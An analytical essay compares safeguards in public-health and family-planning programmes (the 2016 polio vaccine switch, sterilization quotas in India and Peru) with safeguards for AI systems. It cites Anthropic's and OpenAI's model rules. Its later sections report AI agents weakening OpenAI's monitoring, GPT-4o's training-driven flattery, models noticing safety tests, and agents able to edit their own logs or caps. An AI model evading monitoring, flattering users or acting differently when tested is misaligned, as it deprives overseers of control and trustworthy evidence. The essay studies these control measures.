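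Type 2 outbreaks paralysed 318 children between January 2010 and April 2016. From then until the spring of 2024, they paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and GPEI spent over $1.8 billion responding to them. Molodecky and Sutter describe the rise in cases as tenfold. Because the later period is somewhat longer, the yearly rate rose about eightfold, from 50 to just over 410.

These numbers don't prove that keeping the old vaccine would have been better. Suppose type 2 caused two-fifths of the paralysis cases that came directly from the old vaccine. Removing it would then have spared 80 to 160 people a year, or 640 to 1,280 over eight years. Outbreaks paralysed about 2,900 more children than they would have at the earlier rate, so the switch was still followed by a net increase in paralysis, but a smaller one than the headline comparison suggests. Outbreaks might also have grown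 without the switch, because the programme expected to run fewer preventive campaigns.

### Why the outbreaks continued

Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame the response to outbreaks. Pakistan and Syria ended their early outbreaks with several large rounds of vaccination, while Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not. In the fourth year after the switch, 42% of new detections were in places that recent campaigns in the same country had missed. After 44% of new detections, more than three months passed before the next local campaign.

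Cases rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth, but the programme used about 110 million doses in each year. Manufacturers had stopped making the ingredients for type 2 vaccine because of strict rules on containing the virus, so planners were rationing what was left. The outbreak vaccine was also live, which meant a poor campaign could start another outbreak. Of 26 strains that emerged in DR Congo after the switch, 22 came from vaccine used inside the country.

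The other main cause was that GPEI's leaders were slow to see how serious the problem had become. Nobody had defined failure in advance or scheduled a formal review, and leaders changed during the critical period. In the fifth year the outbreaks paralysed more than 1,000 children. By then the same containment rules made it hard for the programme to bring back the old vaccine.

This programme did too little after a drastic step that had a good medical reason, whereas officials in India's sterilization campaign pushed past a target. In both cases, no one was obliged to stop when a condition was missed or a result was bad.

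Molodecky and Sutter propose several safeguards for withdrawing the remaining oral vaccine. The programme would first have to show that it can end outbreaks quickly. Regions with the lowest risk would then stop using the vaccine before the others. Planners would decide beforehand what counts as failure and how to respond to it, review progress every three months and reach a verdict after two years. A group of critics would prepare an alternative plan. Manufacturers would keep making the vaccine so that the programme could start using it again.

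The conclusion of a two-year review would have depended heavily on what the reviewers measured. Two years after the 2016 switch, only four countries had type 2 outbreaks, which looked promising, and reviewers who counted countries would probably have declared success. They would have found the trouble in Nigeria and DR Congo if they had checked whether the programme had closed each outbreak within six months.

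Phased withdrawal also has weaknesses. Success in Europe would be weak evidence that withdrawal would succeed in DR Congo, where far fewer children get routine vaccines. Travellers can also carry the live vaccine's virus from regions that still use it into regions that have stopped, which was a reason for making everyone switch together in 2016.

The situation has improved since the evaluation, though unevenly. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) lists 448 type 2 outbreak cases in 2024, 227 in 2025 and 65 in 2026 by late July. *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026) reports that African countries had closed five outbreaks. But type 2 cases in DR Congo rose from seven in all of 2025 to 55 in 2026 by 23 September, according to GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026). Vaccine-derived type 1 outbreak cases also rose, from three in 2025 to 20 in 2026 by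 mid-July, according to WHO's July update. Type 1 paralyses about ten times as many of the people it infects as type 2 does, and the programme plans to withdraw the vaccine containing it next.

The supply of outbreak vaccine has improved. GPEI's *Polio News* (2026) announced that in February WHO approved a second full manufacturer of a more stable type 2 vaccine, and that the manufacturer expected to make 600 million doses a year. The target for ending type 2 outbreaks is now 2028, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

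### Abolishing the quota

A different safeguard, used in family planning, is to stop giving numerical targets to the people who deal with patients. At the United Nations population conference in Cairo in 1994, 179 governments agreed that coercion had no place in family planning. Governments could keep goals for population growth, but they were not to impose them on health workers as quotas for recruiting clients. India tried removing contraceptive targets in a few areas in 1995 and dropped them nationally in April 1996. Local staff were instead to estimate what people in their area wanted.

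The United States put a similar rule into law in October 1998, partly in response to the reports from Peru. The Tiahrt Amendment applied to family planning projects that received American aid. It banned quotas for births or contraceptive users, and payments to people for accepting a method or to staff for meeting a numerical target. Projects could not withhold food or medical care from anyone who refused contraception. Officials had to report violations to Congress.

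The amendment still allowed numerical estimates for planning and budgets. Some exemption is necessary because a clinic has to know how many pills to order, but it is easy to abuse. Peru's health ministry had also called its targets planning estimates. A better way to tell an estimate from a target is whether a nurse loses anything when the actual count falls short of it.

Quotas persisted in India after 1996. Health workers in Gujarat told Human Rights Watch in 2012 that supervisors still gave them yearly targets and threatened them if they fell short. In November 2014 a surgeon in Chhattisgarh sterilized 83 women in a day, although the official limit was 30. More than a dozen women died after operations there and at nearby camps. Haste may not have caused the deaths, since officials suspected contaminated medicine, but the number of operations is hard to explain without pressure to perform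 many. In 2016 India's Supreme Court told state governments not to set even informal targets, yet the order that threatened health workers' pay was issued in 2020.

Abolishing the quotas still helped. After 1996 nothing on the scale of the Emergency happened again, and critics could point to an official policy when a state broke it. Abolition also doesn't seem to have stopped India from lowering its birth rate, which was the original goal. Indian women had an average of about 3.4 children in the early 1990s and 2.0 by 2019–21. Education and rising incomes explain much of that fall, and sterilization remained the most common method of contraception, so the effect of ending the quotas can't be determined from these figures, but the fall does make it hard to argue that India needed them.

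The American rule also covered only projects with American money. USAID, which distributed most of that money, closed its operations on 1 July 2025, as the Independent Monitoring Board's *The Glass Mountain* (2025) records. A government that pays for its own programme has no foreign donor to impose such a rule.

### What developers tell their models

AI developers also write rules to keep good aims within limits. Two sets of these rules explicitly cover what a model should do when it could do good that nobody has asked for.

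In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic says it wants Claude to have good values and to care about the world. For now, though, it ranks not undermining human oversight above Claude's broader ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and a model could have mistaken values without knowing it. Under the constitution, Claude should keep a strong preference for conventional behaviour. If it disagrees with a task, it should raise concerns or decline, and avoid drastic action on its own. At least for now, it should also rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization.

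A few absolute bans restrict what Claude does without giving it a goal. For example, Claude must never help make biological weapons, but the ban does not tell it to do whatever would stop others from making them. This addresses the danger D'Alessandro described, in which a duty not to kill becomes an aim of minimizing killing. It also means the bans can never conflict, because Claude can satisfy all of them by refusing.

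OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, allows a model to consider OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity when it interprets its instructions, but not to act directly to benefit humanity unless someone tells it to. Under the spec, the model should not adopt goals of its own, including staying in operation, gathering resources or enforcing morality. For longer tasks, the model and user should agree on which subgoals and side effects are acceptable and when the model must check back with the user.

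Neither company treats a good aim as sufficient protection, but they differ on what should remain if the rules fail. A Claude model that ignored its limits would still have decent values if training had worked, but those values might also lead it to act without permission. A model that only carries out instructions has less reason to pursue a cause of its own or to object to bad instructions. Forethought's worry about purely obedient models therefore applies more to OpenAI's approach, while Karnofsky's worry about people who maximize the good applies more to Anthropic's.

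A written rule is also only evidence of what a developer intends. In 2026, OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring even though the Model Spec already required models to stay within an agreed scope. Researchers could test both approaches by giving an agent an ordinary scheduling task in a simulated hospital, where it could save a patient by changing a waiting list it has no permission to change. They would measure how often the agent changed the list, told a doctor instead, or did nothing. A rule that prevented the change by making the agent ignore the patient would be a poor safeguard.

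### Eight safeguards compared

Most safeguards depend on conditions that people take for granted in a clinic or a school. When an AI system does the work, some of those conditions are missing and a few are easier to provide.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | Whether AI systems supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The right figure, and a worker who stops there | Other software can enforce the stop, but people must choose the figure |
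| Ordinary practice as a reference | Safe habits at a familiar scale | Records of human habits exist, but the scale is new |
| Penalty for side effects | Someone who measures the damage | Yes for files and messages, rarely for health or trust |
| Ban on quotas | Managers who don't bring the number back | Partly: training usually needs a score, but developers choose it |
| Consent | People who understand and can refuse | Often for users, seldom for anyone else |
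| Independent measurement | Figures the worker cannot alter | Only if the agent has no control over the records |
| Staged rollout | Early stages that resemble later ones | Easy to arrange, but new powers bring new conditions |
| Power to halt | Authority, and something to go back to | Old models are easy to restore, old arrangements may not be |

### Thresholds and reference points

A threshold helps only if the figure is right, as the 8.5% limit in Texas showed. An organization can also lower a threshold that it both sets and has to meet. The polio programme's first plan called for a stockpile of 750 million doses, but in the years before the switch, planners forecast how many outbreaks to expect and decided that 519 million would be enough.

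AI developers have the same freedom. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The company promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. That is better than quietly dropping a condition, but it still lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's threshold. Requiring an outside regulator to approve any change would reduce the temptation to relax safeguards.

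Thresholds on individual actions work better for AI systems than for officials. India's central government had no practical way to prevent a district officer from sterilizing more people than the quota required, whereas a payment system with a cap of 100 transfers can reject an agent's 101st. A model can keep adding to a quantity long after passing its target, as GPT-4o mini did, but separate software can enforce a cap even if the model doesn't stop on its own. However, the cap covers only the quantities that somebody thought to limit, and an agent that can edit the payment system can remove it.

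Using ordinary practice as a reference assumes that ordinary practice is safe, which was false in Peru's clinics. It also assumes that decisions are made on a familiar scale. Suppose one ordinary decision in a million causes a serious accident. A clerk who makes 10,000 decisions a year would cause about one accident a century, while a million copies of an AI system working at the same pace would cause about 10,000 a year. A million clerks would cause as many, but they would make different mistakes in different places, whereas copies of one model can make the same mistake in the same week, before anyone has had time to learn from it.

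Penalties for side effects have an equivalent in public programmes. A ministry could have cut the budget of any Indian state where child vaccination fell during the sterilization drive, but the evidence came from a 1982 survey, too late to apply the penalty. Some side effects of AI agents are easier to detect, because software can record every file an agent changes. Researchers would still need a survey to find out whether an agent's messages had made patients distrust their doctors.

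Choosing a baseline is difficult for both public programmes and AI systems. A penalty on departures from the status quo would have discouraged the polio programme from withdrawing a vaccine that was paralysing children every year. The planners were right to count the harm of doing nothing, but they prepared poorly for the withdrawal, and a penalty on change would not have helped them see that the stockpile was too small.

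### Measuring without rewarding

A complete ban on numerical targets would be impractical for AI, because most training works by raising a score. But the Tiahrt Amendment's distinction between numbers used for planning and numbers that people must reach carries over well. A developer can measure something without rewarding the model for it. For example, OpenAI could have tracked the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to ChatGPT's flattery without using them in training.

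Developers can check for forbidden targets more easily than ministries can, because a reward used in training has to be in the code, where colleagues or auditors can look for it. An Indian supervisor could bring back a forbidden target with a phone call.

Leaving a test out of training doesn't prevent a team from optimising for it through selection. Suppose a team leaves an honesty test out of training but builds 20 versions of a model and releases whichever scores highest on the test. Some of the winner's lead may be luck or a flaw in the test, and if the team repeats this every month, the test gradually becomes a target. Keeping a second test back until after the choice would show how much of the improvement was real, but the team must not then use that test to choose again.

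### People who can refuse

Consent protects patients when they understand the operation and can refuse without penalty. Celia Ramos signed a form in Peru when neither condition was met. An AI agent that asks permission before each risky step can fail in a similar way. If it asks 200 times a day, its user will soon approve every request without reading it, but the record will still show consent each time. Asking only before actions that are hard to undo would probably protect the user better.

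People outside the conversation are a bigger problem. A company can authorize an agent to email 50,000 strangers who never agreed to it. Public programmes handle such cases with laws, complaints procedures and courts, which work after the event and need someone to hold responsible. AI systems increase the need for these safeguards because one user can now affect many more people.

Workers' right to refuse is another safeguard. Health workers in Peru lost the right to decline a procedure, which left every patient they saw without that protection. Anthropic's constitution gives Claude something close to this right. Claude may decline a task it finds wrong, even one from Anthropic, as long as it doesn't resist through deception or sabotage.

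Refusal is a stronger safeguard when an order goes to many people than when it goes to many copies of one AI model. If officials send an abusive order to 1,000 nurses, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about two in a billion. If they send it to 1,000 copies of one model that all respond alike, and there is a 2% chance that models of this kind would report it, the chance that none does is 98%. Real nurses influence one another and real copies vary a little, so the true gap is smaller. It is still a good reason to have some people carry out orders, or at least to use models from different developers, when a programme has power over people who cannot easily refuse.

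### Figures from outside

The polio programme has had an independent monitoring board since 2010. The board gets much of its data from the programme but does its own analysis, and it doesn't show the programme drafts before publication. In 2023 it judged that the programme would probably miss its goal of stopping wild polio by the end of the year, and that vaccine-derived polio was not under control. The programme missed its deadlines for both.

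The board only gives advice, so it could be right and still be unable to make anyone act. OpenAI's expert testers were in much the same position when they said the flattering version of GPT-4o felt wrong. Independent measurement works as a safeguard only if a bad result has consequences that the people running the programme cannot waive.

An AI agent with broad access may be able to change the logs that describe its own work, whereas English hospitals could not alter the national death records. The remedy is to store the logs where the agent cannot edit them, which is ordinary practice in accounting and fairly cheap.

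The other, harder difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output during safety tests sometimes included remarks that it was probably being tested. Pupils also know when they are sitting an exam, but an exam measures ability, and they cannot fake knowing algebra. Good behaviour in a safety test is weaker evidence because the test measures how a model tends to behave, which can change outside the test. Checking samples of its real work afterwards avoids much of this problem.

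### Going slowly and turning back

Developers can stage a rollout more easily than a health ministry. They can give a new model to 1% of users, compare it with the old one, and expand or withdraw it within hours. The polio programme took years to learn that its switch was failing, because the number of children born without protection against type 2 grew gradually and the virus spread undetected.

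A fast trial finds common faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose a model deletes a customer's database once in a million tasks. A trial of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing, yet after a full release, at 10 million tasks a day, the model would delete about ten databases a day. A larger trial would catch this fault, but no trial of any size will catch one that appears only when conditions change, such as when companies start giving the model control of their payments. A phased withdrawal of a polio vaccine has the same problem when it is tried in regions with good routine vaccination. Developers therefore need to introduce a model's powers gradually, as well as its users, and repeat the trial each time they add a power.

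Halting has to be possible, and someone has to be willing to do it. India's campaign ended because voters could remove the government. In the polio programme, nobody had agreed what would count as failure, so nobody ever had to decide whether to stop. AI developers could define failure in advance fairly easily, for instance by setting a rate of unauthorized actions at which an agent is automatically suspended until people outside the product team approve its return. The suspension must run on systems the agent cannot change, because agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring during routine work.

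Restoring an old model is much easier than restoring an old vaccine. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But restoring a model doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as deleting files or sending messages, so rollback protects people best when irreversible actions require approval first.

It is harder to decide to switch off a system with a good purpose than a harmful one, because switching it off hurts the people who rely on it. If a system that schedules operations for a whole hospital begins to make dangerous mistakes, switching it off delays every patient on the list, so managers will be tempted to wait for one more review. They would have less reason to wait if the hospital kept enough staff who could still do the scheduling by hand, and had them practise. Without such staff, the hospital would be in the same position as the polio programme after manufacturers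 stopped making the type 2 vaccine, with clear evidence of harm but no quick way to return to what it did before.
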